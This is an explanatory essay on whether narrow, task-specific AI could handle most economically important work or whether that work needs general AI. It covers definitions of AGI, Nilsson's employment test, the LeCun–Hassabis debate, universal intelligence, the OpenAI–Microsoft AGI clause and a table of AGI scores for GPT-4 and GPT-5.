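# Whether narrow AI is enough for economically important work

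## Narrow AI, general AI, tasks and jobs

Narrow artificial intelligence does only one kind of task, such as playing chess or flagging suspicious card payments. General artificial intelligence would do most of what people can do with their minds. For decades engineers could build only narrow AI, and much of it was worth what it cost. Many researchers still wanted general AI, some out of scientific curiosity and some because they thought nothing less could ever automate paid work as a whole. That claim about work is still disputed, and the dispute is easily confused because people use "narrow" and "general" for several different properties.

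### Narrow systems and general-purpose models

A narrow, or specialised, AI system can do only one task or a small family of related tasks. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue could not apply its skill to any other problem without substantial reprogramming by people, as Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) point out in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, a roadmap by twelve researchers who wanted to build general AI.

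A payroll program has to contain a fair amount of tax law to work out employees' deductions, yet no employee can get tax advice from it. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, explain that the designers of such programs decide in advance how the program will use its knowledge, so someone would have to recode the payroll system before it could use the same knowledge to give advice. A program can therefore be narrow even when it contains the facts needed for another task, because it has no way to use them for that task.

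A general-purpose model is a single trained model that people can use for many unrelated tasks, with or without further adaptation. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025), introducing the *International AI safety report 2025*, gives writing, coding, translating and generating images as examples of what such systems do. For instance, a person can use the same chatbot to translate a landlord's letter and repair a spreadsheet formula.

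A general-purpose model is not necessarily artificial general intelligence (AGI), and what counts as AGI depends on the definition. In their IBM explainer *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, Bergmann and Downie (2024) describe AGI as a hypothetical stage at which a system matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities "across any task", and add that academics do not agree on what would qualify. Existing models are very broad but uneven. The blog post *AI Safety* (2026) quotes the second International AI Safety Report, which describes the performance of leading systems as "jagged", with gold-medal mathematics alongside failures at some seemingly simple tasks.

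### Tasks and jobs

A task is a unit of work with its own output, such as reading one scan or drafting one contract. A job is a bundle of tasks assigned to one worker. A hotel receptionist checks guests in, takes payments and answers the telephone, and each of these tasks has an output that somebody could inspect. The receptionist also does things that may not be in the job description, such as finding a bed for a family whose room has flooded, or noticing that a man has been standing by the lift for two hours.

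The set of tasks that makes up a job can change. When a hotel installs a check-in kiosk, it removes one task from the receptionist's job, but the job remains, with a different mix of tasks. The OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, says in describing its work on AI and skills that technological development usually transforms jobs and tasks.

When someone claims that machines can do "most work", it matters a great deal whether they are counting tasks or jobs. Imagine an economy of 100 jobs, each made up of ten tasks, and machines that can do nine of the ten tasks in every job. The machines can do 90 per cent of the tasks but no complete job. Now imagine machines that can do every task in 90 of the jobs and none in the other ten. They can also do 90 per cent of the tasks, but they can do 90 per cent of the jobs as well. The share of tasks is the same in both economies, so it misses a difference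 that would be obvious to workers.

### Two senses of breadth

Breadth of performance is how many different tasks a system can already do well. Breadth of learning is how many different tasks it can learn to do well, and how quickly. A school-leaver on the first day of work has little breadth of performance but a lot of breadth of learning. There may be no job they can do yet, and dozens they could do after a few weeks of training.

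The opposite profile is also possible. *What is AGI?*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, describes a hypothetical team that combines many of the best narrow algorithms into one "Kludge AI". It would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. MIRI concedes that this also describes most individual people. But the Kludge AI could not be relied on to apply what it had learned in one domain to another, or to solve fairly arbitrary problems in fairly arbitrary environments, so MIRI would not call it generally intelligent, however many skills it had.

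Adams and colleagues lean the same way. Their first requirement for an AGI is that new tasks must not require anyone to reprogram the system. It may change its own structure, even dramatically, but without a programmer's intervention. They had in mind IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Moving Watson's technology into insurance or call-centre support would have taken significant reprogramming, with people scoring the relevant data by hand. They compared this to doing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task.

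Every computer is already general in one sense. Alan Turing showed that one universal machine, given the right program, can do the work of any special-purpose computing machine. Nilsson (2008), in the lecture *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, quotes Turing's conclusion that the problem of engineering many machines gives way to "the office work of 'programming'" a single one. A payroll computer can run any other program, but somebody has to write it, and with narrow systems people do this work again for every task. A system that could learn a wide range of tasks from instructions and examples would take over much of that work.

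Both kinds of breadth come in degrees. Goertzel grants in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that "general" is a problematic word, because any real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. Some systems can still be more general than others. Calling a system "general" without qualification means it is broad enough for some purpose, which needs to be stated.

### Narrow ability and narrow use

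Narrow use means that a user gives a system only one task, whatever else it could do. It is easy to confuse with narrow ability, which is a limit of the system itself, because the two can look identical from outside.

Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a general-purpose model, which means training it further on examples of one kind of work, here 200,000 settled claims. Given a claim form and photographs, the model now proposes a payment and drafts the letter. Staff use it through an interface that only lets them process claims. Is this a narrow system?

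The screen doesn't determine whether the model is narrow, since removing it would leave the model's abilities unchanged. Fine-tuning is harder to judge because it alters the model itself, and heavy fine-tuning can make a model worse at things outside the new training data. The answer depends on whether the model, without the screen, can still do things like translate a letter or find a bug in a program, and on how many examples it needs before it can handle mortgage applications. If it does well on these tests, the insurer owns a general-purpose model in narrow use. If it has lost nearly every ability except handling claims, and learns new tasks no more easily than an untrained model would, the insurer owns a narrow system derived from a general-purpose model. A small model trained from scratch on claims alone would clearly be narrow, even if a larger general-purpose model had labelled its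 training data.

In practice, a general-purpose model refined for a specific task will usually keep much of its breadth. The second International AI Safety Report, in the extract that *AI Safety* reproduces, lists "refining models for specific tasks" among the techniques behind recent gains in general-purpose AI, so it evidently still counts refined models as general-purpose.

If the fine-tuned model handles claims well, the insurer has learned that narrow use is profitable, but not that a narrow system would have been enough. A claim may depend on what a burst pipe does to a parquet floor, or be written in Portuguese, and the model may have learned about parquet and Portuguese before it was trained on any claims. A model built only for claims that did as well would be better evidence that a narrow system is enough.

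### From general problem solvers to "AGI"

The founders of AI aimed for generality. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer study, which gave the field its name, was based on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon named their program of the late 1950s the General Problem Solver. It compared the current state of a problem with the goal and searched for a step that would reduce the difference, a method that in principle did not depend on the subject. Nilsson (2010), in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, recalls Simon's forecast in a 1957 talk that the range of problems machines could handle would, "in a visible future", match the range to which people had applied their minds.

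Some of the same people expected particular tasks to require general intelligence. Newell and his co-authors wrote in 1958 that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. But as MIRI notes, they also allowed that there might be a trick to chess, as different from human thought as the wheel is from the leg, that would be extremely effective but no help in understanding how people think. Deep Blue played chess using this kind of trick.

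General programs made slow progress, and funding and confidence declined in the period that researchers call the AI winter. Nils Nilsson, who worked in the field for fifty years, describes in his history of AI how his colleagues became less ambitious. They made fewer bold predictions, tried to help human workers more than to replace them, and began to be satisfied with "adding bits of intelligence here and there" to larger computer systems. John McCarthy, one of the organisers at Dartmouth, complained in *From Here to Human-Level AI* that slow progress and the demand to exploit existing discoveries had led many to redefine AI mistakenly, in some cases by leaving to people the parts of a task that a human-level program would have to do. His complaint is relevant to any narrow system that seems to be doing a whole job, because people may be doing part of it.

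In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) called specialised programs "performance programs". Their competence was confined to particular areas of expertise, as with the expert systems that companies had bought in the 1980s. He thought the field was turning toward a new generation of programs with general, humanlike competence, which would use performance programs as tools, much as people do. He called these general programs "habile", or handy. On this view, narrow systems keep their value, and the general system chooses which of them to use. The shift was slow, however, and in the 2008 lecture Nilsson was still telling students that there was little work toward human-level AI, and asking them why.

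By then the goal of building general AI had a new name, "artificial general intelligence". Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, had used the term in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper on future weapons, but few people noticed. It spread through Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who around 2002 was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on systems of broad, human-level ability. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would be controversial. He asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already contrasting "strong AI" with "narrow AI", but philosophers used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds, and its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed insulting to the people who had built Deep Blue. The new term thus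 came into use to distinguish systems of broad ability from specialised ones.

### Nilsson's employment test

Another approach ties human-level AI to paid work. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work. Turing had suggested judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in conversation, and in his 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, Nilsson proposed replacing that with what he called the employment test. He asked that AI programs be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and proposed measuring progress by "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines", according to a passage reproduced by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies future technologies.

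Nilsson's score is the percentage of listed jobs that machines can do acceptably. If they could do 300 jobs on a list of 1,500, the score would be 20 per cent. Nilsson drew a sample of 22 jobs from America's Job Bank, which listed more than 1,500. The sample included computer programmer, paralegal, marriage counsellor, dishwasher and roofer's helper, so the test covered both office and manual work. Nilsson's reply to colleagues who might protest that nobody would ever automate all those jobs was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" Each job counts equally in the score, so geographers have the same weight as retail salespeople, though shops employ far more people than geography does.

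MIRI reports that Nilsson later loosened one condition, requiring only the capability to automate a job, whether or not any employer has done so. This was partly because many present jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. MIRI suggests running the test by setting a vocational exam for each economically important job. It admits that this seems a little unfair, since probably no single human could pass a long list of such exams.

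The admission exposes a gap in the test, which measures how many jobs a system can do but not how many it could learn. A person fails because they can do too few of the jobs, though they could learn far more. Under Nilsson's formula, a collection of 1,500 separate programs, one for each job, could score 100 per cent even if none of them could learn another. Some restatements of the test are looser. *Artificial general intelligence* (2026), an encyclopaedia-style article, describes a machine that does "an economically important job" at least as well as people do. This version leaves out the fraction of jobs, so one good narrow system would pass.

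In the abstract of his 2005 article, which Adams and colleagues quote, Nilsson claimed that real human-level AI would necessarily imply that machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay. He did not claim the reverse, that machines able to do those tasks would have human-level AI. His book likewise says that human-level AI means "at least" knowing how to build machines that can do what people now earn money by doing. In the article, he argued against pursuing automation through special-purpose systems. He wanted researchers to build "educable" systems instead, which would start with minimal but still extensive built-in abilities and could then learn, or be taught, any of the thousands of jobs that people do.

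Part of his reason appears in a challenge he set in 1996, which Nilsson repeats in the book. The challenge was to build a robot that runs errands in an ordinary office building and leave it there for a year without sending it back to the factory for reprogramming. He did not think the builders could program it in advance for every task. People in the building would base their requests on what they knew the robot could sense and reach, and no programmer would have anticipated all of them, so the robot would have to plan and learn on the job. This argument depends on the nature of the work, so it could be right about errand-running and wrong about, say, proofreading. It also leaves open whether 1,500 specialised programs, if someone built them all, would lack anything an employer would pay for.

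The question is whether systems that can each do only one task or a few related tasks are enough for economically important work, or whether that work needs a system that can do, or learn to do, many different things.

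## The argument that useful AI need not be general

Employers and customers pay for particular outputs. A bank that wants to stop card fraud needs a system that flags suspicious payments, and it gains nothing if the same system can also write sonnets. The sufficiency argument extends this thought from fraud detection to economically important work in general. In full, it has four premises:

1. Valuable work can be specified well enough in advance for someone to build a system for it.
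2. A system built for a task does it at least as well as a general one.
3. Building and running a system for each task costs less than the labour it replaces.
4. Tasks done separately add up to the work.

If all four are true, narrow systems are enough. Later sections test each premise in turn.

The premises look safe for letter sorting. A postal service can say exactly what it wants from an address reader, which is the right postcode for each envelope. If a purpose-built reader gets as many postcodes right as a general-purpose model would, the service loses nothing by choosing it. The development cost is small when spread over billions of envelopes, and a sorted letter is equally useful whoever delivers it. Delivery fits the premises less well, because carriers meet locked gates, loose dogs and residents who have moved, and nobody has a complete list of the situations they might face.

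The premise about quality compares a narrow system with a general one, while the premise about cost compares it with a human worker. Strictly speaking, a narrow system only has to match the worker to be enough for the task. But if a general-purpose model did the task better for the same money, employers would buy that model instead, even if the narrow system was good enough. Employers would also compare the prices of the two systems, which the premise about cost leaves out.

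### Three strengths of the conclusion

"Enough for economically important work" can mean at least three things. The weakest claim is that narrow systems are enough for some very valuable work. A stronger claim is that they are enough for most paid work, measured by what employers pay for it. The strongest is that they are enough to replace labour fully, with AI doing almost all paid work better and more cheaply than people.

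The philosopher Nick Bostrom seems to have accepted the weakest claim but doubted the strongest in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He expected specialised systems to have many uses, but thought that some profound issues would arise only with machines general enough "to substitute for humans across the board" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, 2026).

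Defenders of narrow AI often cite examples such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. One good example is enough to prove the weakest claim, that a narrow system can be useful. To show that narrow systems are enough for most paid work, a list of examples must also include a figure for the total amount of work they cover. Suppose an economy pays $10 trillion a year in wages, and ten narrow systems each do work that used to cost $1 billion. Together they cover 0.1% of the wage bill, and it would take 5,000 such systems to cover half. A system may also be very valuable because it does something people could not do at any price, in which case its value does not measure how much existing work machines could take over.

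The examples are also a biased sample. Companies have good reason to start with tasks that are easy to specify, come in huge numbers and can be done separately from other work. The successes therefore come from the part of the economy where the four premises are most likely to be true, and they don't show that the rest of the economy is like it.

The premises need to hold for only a few valuable tasks to support the weakest claim, but for nearly every task, including tasks that do not exist yet, to support full replacement. Even a few failures can seriously weaken the case for full replacement, as in the imagined economy where machines could do nine tasks in ten but no complete job.

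### The argument from human specialisation

The fullest recent statement of the case for specialised AI relies on people as its main example. It comes from Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. One of the co-authors is Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award and until recently a leading AI researcher at Meta. The core of the argument is short:

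- Human intelligence is specialised, not general.
- People are nevertheless very useful.
- So an AI system can be very useful without being general.

Nobody is likely to dispute that people are useful, so Goldfeder and colleagues mainly argue that people are specialised. They think that those who call human intelligence general conflate two ideas. The first is that an average educated person can do a wide range of things, such as planning, walking, handling small objects and thinking abstractly. The second is that human intelligence can specialise in any task, such as medicine, plumbing or chess.

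Goldfeder and colleagues answer the first idea by asking the educated person to play chess like a grandmaster or compose a symphony like Beethoven. They answer the second with the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many people regard as the greatest chess player ever. If human intelligence could specialise in anything, Carlsen would show what it can do when it specialises in chess. Yet the best computers play far better than he does, and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly hard. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans as a species are bad at it.

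They attribute this to natural selection, which made people good at what they needed to survive in the physical world, and those skills feel easy. For computers, by contrast, walking is hard and chess is fairly easy, a pattern that researchers call Moravec's paradox. On this account, people feel that their intelligence is general because they cannot see their own blind spots.

The chess example shows that the best human is far from the best possible player, but it is less clear that this makes people specialised. Generality depends on breadth rather than skill at any one task, so a person who plays poor chess, speaks two languages and can fix a tap is more general than a program that only plays superb chess. Carlsen's career is also a problem for the evolutionary explanation. His ancestors did not need chess to survive, so his brain must be able to learn some things far from anything it evolved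 to do.

The conclusion is also modest. Goldfeder and colleagues say that AI can be "groundbreaking and powerful" without being general, which commits them only to the weakest of the three claims. The argument from people does not depend on their other arguments for specialisation, which draw on biology, markets and machine learning and concern whether specialised systems perform better than general ones.

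### LeCun, Hassabis and Musk

In an earlier talk in Paris, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, LeCun said that Meta avoided the term AGI because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized". On a podcast, he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". He said that people are terrible at chess because they lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

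In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder reports in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in what it learns, as the "no free lunch" theorem implies. But he thought that brains were still "extremely general", because in principle a system with the right architecture can learn anything computable. As for chess, he found it amazing that people had invented the game at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, posted that he agreed with Hassabis.

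LeCun was asking how well people play chess compared with the best possible player, while Hassabis's remark about inventing chess was about how far people had got from where they started. Both can be right about the facts and still disagree about whether to call people general, so the meaning of "universal" matters here.

### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence mathematically, with a measure meant to apply to any system, human or not. The definition formalizes each part of the informal idea that intelligence is a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

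An agent is anything that acts, such as a person or a program. It sends actions to an environment, and the environment sends back observations and a numerical reward. A game of chess can be an environment, with a reward for winning, and so can a warehouse, with a reward for each parcel on the right shelf. The total reward that any environment pays out can never exceed 1. To get an agent's universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter add up its expected rewards over every such environment that a computer could simulate, with a weight for each:

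Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

In this formula, π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

In a toy example with only three environments, a guessing game takes 3 bits to describe, a small maze takes 5 and chess takes 12. (Real descriptions would be much longer.) Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/4,096. A perfect chess machine that earns nothing elsewhere scores 1/4,096, or about 0.00024. A mediocre learner that earns 0.4 in each of the other two environments and nothing at chess scores 0.0625, which is 256 times as much.

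Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue has less universal intelligence than a very simple program that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. Nine times in ten this program repeats whatever has worked best, and otherwise it acts at random. It ranks higher because it can exploit simple patterns in a huge number of environments, while Deep Blue can only play chess. Deep Blue also could not have coped with a change in the rules of chess unless people had reworked it, whereas Kasparov would still have been a formidable player.

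This supports the weakest version of the sufficiency argument. A system can have almost no universal intelligence and still be excellent at a complex task that somebody will pay for. The small table-keeping program is more universally intelligent than Deep Blue, but it is hard to think of anyone who would pay to use it.

It also partly supports LeCun's view. Legg and Hutter did not know how well people would score. They noted that much of the human brain is devoted to processing information from the senses and so is "quite specialised", and they wondered whether some learning algorithms might compare well with it. If "general" means "universal", Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg raised the same doubt about people eighteen years before LeCun's podcast.

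The universal intelligence measure is hard to use in practice. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that it is only asymptotically computable, which means that a computer can get ever closer to the value but never calculate it exactly. The weights it gives to different environments are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple hypotheses, as a reason for favouring simple environments.

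Weighting tasks by simplicity would be odd when the question is about work. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any single score for general intelligence is arbitrary because there is no neutral way to list and weight all possible goals and environments. Paid work is easier to score because tasks already have prices. Replacing Legg and Hutter's simplicity weights with the wages employers pay for each task would give a rough measure of how much of the economy a system could handle. Deep Blue would still score close to zero, but the table-keeping program would too.

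### Turing machines and finite brains

Hassabis claimed that a general system with sufficient data, memory and time could in theory learn whatever a computer can compute, and that brains and today's large AI models are approximate Turing machines. "Turing machine" here means Turing's universal machine, which is idealised to have unlimited memory. He did not claim that people are universally intelligent.

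*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves that no computable predictor can learn to predict every computable sequence, so a machine that can run any program still cannot learn every pattern that programs can produce. For any program that reads a string of 0s and 1s and guesses the next digit, we can build a string by running the program at each step and writing down the digit it did not guess. The program gets every digit of this string wrong, and extra time and memory would not help. Yet a second program can easily generate the string by running the first and flipping each guess. If brains learn by some computable method, there are computable patterns that they cannot learn from data alone.

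Perhaps Hassabis meant the weaker claim that a person with enough paper and patience can carry out any program they are given. That is true, but it makes people general only in the way every computer is, because someone still has to write the program.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply differently. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines, but they accept this for the sake of argument because real brains have finite time, memory and attention. They say people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems within those limits.

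Arithmetic supports the argument that useful AI need not be general. A rule that gives a yes or no answer for every combination of ten yes-or-no facts must cover 1,024 combinations, so there are 2^1,024 possible rules, a number with 309 digits. With 60 facts, writing down a typical rule would take about a billion billion bits. No person could learn more than a tiny fraction of such rules.

But no finite machine could either, and almost all of these rules are patternless and useless ones that nobody will ever pay to have followed. For questions about work, the right comparison is the work that employers now pay people to do, not the space of all possible problems. People cover practically all of that work, because it consists of things that somebody has learned to do. They can be narrow specialists among all conceivable minds and still be as general as the economy has so far required.

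### The breadth of an ordinary educated person

The inference from people to AI is valid only if "general" means the same thing throughout. If it means able to handle every computable problem, then people are useful without being general, and a useful AI system need not be general either. But hardly anyone who thinks that work requires general AI means something that broad. An employer who wants an assistant able to book travel, draft a budget and calm an angry supplier is not asking for one that can handle every computable problem.

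Now suppose "general" means only having the breadth of an ordinary educated person. Ordinary educated people have that breadth by definition, so the claim that people are not general is false and the argument fails. The challenge to play like a grandmaster doesn't change this, because it tests for outstanding skill at one thing, which ordinary breadth doesn't require.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel sensibly treat generality as a matter of degree, as Goertzel does, and like LeCun they acknowledge that human abilities are limited. People cannot sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and almost all human plans would fail in the deep sea or the middle of a star. Still, they write, chess machines and self-driving cars are narrow compared with people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". A self-driving car with a chessboard in front of its camera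 could not make a legal move, and a chess program could not find its way to city hall.

A sheepdog is a better example of a living thing that is useful without human breadth. It has far less breadth than an educated person, yet farmers have long found sheepdogs worth keeping. The argument works, but it supports only the weakest conclusion, that something can be useful without being general, which the usefulness of address-reading machines and fraud detectors shows more directly. It does not show that specialised animals or machines could do most paid work.

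People are also useful partly because they can learn new tasks, and a narrow system by definition cannot learn much outside its own. Goldfeder and colleagues agree that humans can do or quickly learn a wide range of things, and the goal they propose for AI, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", is also about learning quickly. LeCun has since gone further. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, he holds that real intelligence lies in solving new problems without prior training, not in accumulated skills. So what these researchers call a specialist is closer to a person who learns quickly than to a single-task system like Deep Blue. Employers often hire people when they cannot say in advance everything the job will involve. People's usefulness is therefore poor evidence for the premise that work can be specified in advance, and if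 anything it counts slightly against it.

### What one specialised worker needs

The argument might be stronger if it compared AI with one worker instead of the whole human species. A tax adviser gives only tax advice at work. If clients pay only for that advice, a system with that one skill might be worth as much to them.

But the tax adviser has many other abilities, and the skill may depend on them. Hosseinioun, Neffke and colleagues (2025), in *Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital*, looked for such dependencies in US government surveys of nearly a thousand occupations. The surveys rate the level of each skill an occupation requires, from 0 to 7. The researchers sorted 120 skills by how widely jobs call for them. General skills, such as spoken expression and English, had a median level of 3.34 across occupations, while specific skills, such as programming, had a median of 0.87.

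Hosseinioun and colleagues then looked for pairs of skills where occupations that require one usually require the other, but not vice versa. For example, occupations that require programming are likely to require mathematics, but many occupations require mathematics and no programming. They infer from this asymmetry that programming depends on mathematics. When they did this for every pair, most of the dependencies formed a hierarchy, with general skills at the base and many specialist skills resting on them. They call those specialist skills "nested".

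Occupations that demand more of the nested skills pay better, but much of that wage premium disappeared once the researchers controlled for general skills. They conclude that most of the financial return to specialising depends on having built up general skills first. If they are right, a tax adviser's income depends on general skills as well as knowledge of tax law.

Some specialist skills, such as repairing things, do not fit the pattern because they do not rest mainly on general skills. Occupations that rely on these "un-nested" skills tend to pay less, but after the same statistical control the penalty became a premium about as large as the one for nested skills. Employers evidently value these skills, and the jobs pay less because they tend to require less general skill. This leaves some room for the sufficiency argument, although a skill that depends little on spoken expression or mathematics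 may still depend on dexterity and vision, which are hard to build.

The study covers only people, so it doesn't show how much of the dependency would apply to machines. Some of it probably comes from the way people learn. A student has to be able to read before studying tax law, but a programmer can put tax rules straight into software, so this kind of dependency is no reason to think a tax program needs to be broad. Other dependencies come from doing the work. For example, a client might write that her brother paid the deposit on her flat and that she is "sorting it out with him when the car sells". Before anyone can apply a rule about gifts or loans, someone has to work out what the two agreed, which takes ordinary knowledge of families, cars and English. A system built only for this job would also need much of that knowledge, or a person would have to keep supplying it. The survey data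 do not separate the two kinds of dependency, because every worker in the data both learned the job and does it.

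## The objection that breadth is what AGI means

Some people conclude from the sufficiency argument that a narrow system could be AGI. A person could accept all four of the argument's premises and still reject that conclusion. On this view, if narrow systems took over every valuable task in the economy, including the tax adviser's, that would show that they are extremely useful, but not that any of them is AGI. AGI means artificial general intelligence, and a system that can only give tax advice is not general, however valuable its advice is.

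This objection is about the concept of AGI. It is easy to confuse with the claim that narrow systems could never do all economically important tasks, but neither claim implies the other. Someone can think that "AGI" means a broad system and also that the economy has little need of one, or define AGI by the work it does and believe that only a broad system could do it.

In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes two pieces he published on the same day in October 2025. One was a *New York Times* op-ed urging the industry to concentrate on "narrow, specialized A.I. tools engineered for particular problems". The other was a paper, with more than 30 co-authors, that defines AGI by its breadth. The two are consistent because Marcus thinks AGI could change the world but may be the wrong goal for now.

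None of the four premises refers to AGI, so the objection does not contradict any of them. It applies only to people who also claim that systems that do enough valuable work are AGI, and whether they are wrong depends on how AGI is defined.

### The OpenAI Charter and the $100 billion clause

OpenAI's Charter, first published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Like Nilsson's employment test, this definition is based on work, and it requires breadth only through the word "most". No single task makes up most of the economy, so one narrow system could not qualify, though the plural "systems" leaves it unclear whether thousands of them could qualify together. It is also unclear whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages. The description attached to OpenAI's home page in 2026 more loosely calls AGI "a system that can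 solve human-level problems", with no mention of the economy.

For some years a great deal of money depended on the definition of AGI. Under a clause in OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through successive announcements. In December 2024, The Information reported that under an unpublished 2023 agreement between the two companies, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate all the profit to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

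In October 2025 the companies added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Both companies had already played down the idea of a single threshold. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin* recounts that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had called any claim by his company to an AGI milestone "nonsensical benchmark hacking". OpenAI had written that it now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

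A new agreement in April 2026 seems to have ended the arrangement. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI will pay it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause is dead. Calendar dates and a cap have replaced it, and neither requires a judgement from a panel of experts.

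### The iPhone

The profit threshold is the only definition in this dispute that a single narrow product could meet. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) reject it for this reason in *A Definition of AGI*, which Marcus co-signed, pointing out that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can generate billions of dollars in value without being generally intelligent. Marcus adds that iPhones have earned Apple hundreds of billions in profit, so Apple would have passed the $100 billion threshold several times over.

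The iPhone is a slightly odd example because it is a general-purpose computer and most of what it does is not AI. The reported clause also applied only to OpenAI's systems. A better example would be an OpenAI system that could only choose advertisements. If it were profitable enough, the company would have met the threshold with a narrow system.

However, the example counts only against defining AGI by profit. An iPhone does not outperform people at most economically valuable work, and neither would the advertising system, so the Charter's definition excludes both. Marcus separately objects that definitions based on the share of jobs machines take over mix facts about capital and wages with facts about cognition.

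### DeepMind's separate scales for performance and generality

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a scheme that rates a system's performance and separately classifies the system as narrow or general. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* lists the six performance levels as No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. A chess program that beats everybody can therefore rate very highly for performance and still be narrow.

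By contrast, the DeepMind team rated ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI", the lowest level for a general AI system, because it was about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better, at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the team reserved the label that best fits earlier ideas of AGI, "Competent AGI", for the next level. They thought no public system had reached that level.

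The scheme lets someone rate a narrow system as highly as it deserves without calling it general, but it doesn't define the boundary between narrow and general. Scientific American notes that the DeepMind paper does not specify which tasks to test, or how many a system must handle before it stops being narrow. Two people could apply the scheme to a system that does 40 kinds of office work and disagree about whether it is narrow or general.

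DeepMind's scheme also leaves out physical work. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world when it became obvious that robots would keep struggling to handle objects. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected machines that could grease a car and play office politics, but later definitions included at most the second of these. The Charter doesn't exclude physical work, so a plumber's work counts towards its total.

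### Ten abilities worth 10 per cent each

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. They measure this using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, which psychologists developed over about a century by studying how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. They take ten broad abilities from the theory and make each worth 10 per cent of an "AGI score", with 100 per cent meaning AGI.

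| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find a battery's warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that fits flights and a meeting | 0% | 7% |
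| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what somebody discussed yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find a path through a pictured maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
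| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The 57 per cent score dates from 2025, and OpenAI has released newer models since. The project's website still listed only these two scores in August 2026, so they are a poor guide to how current systems would do.

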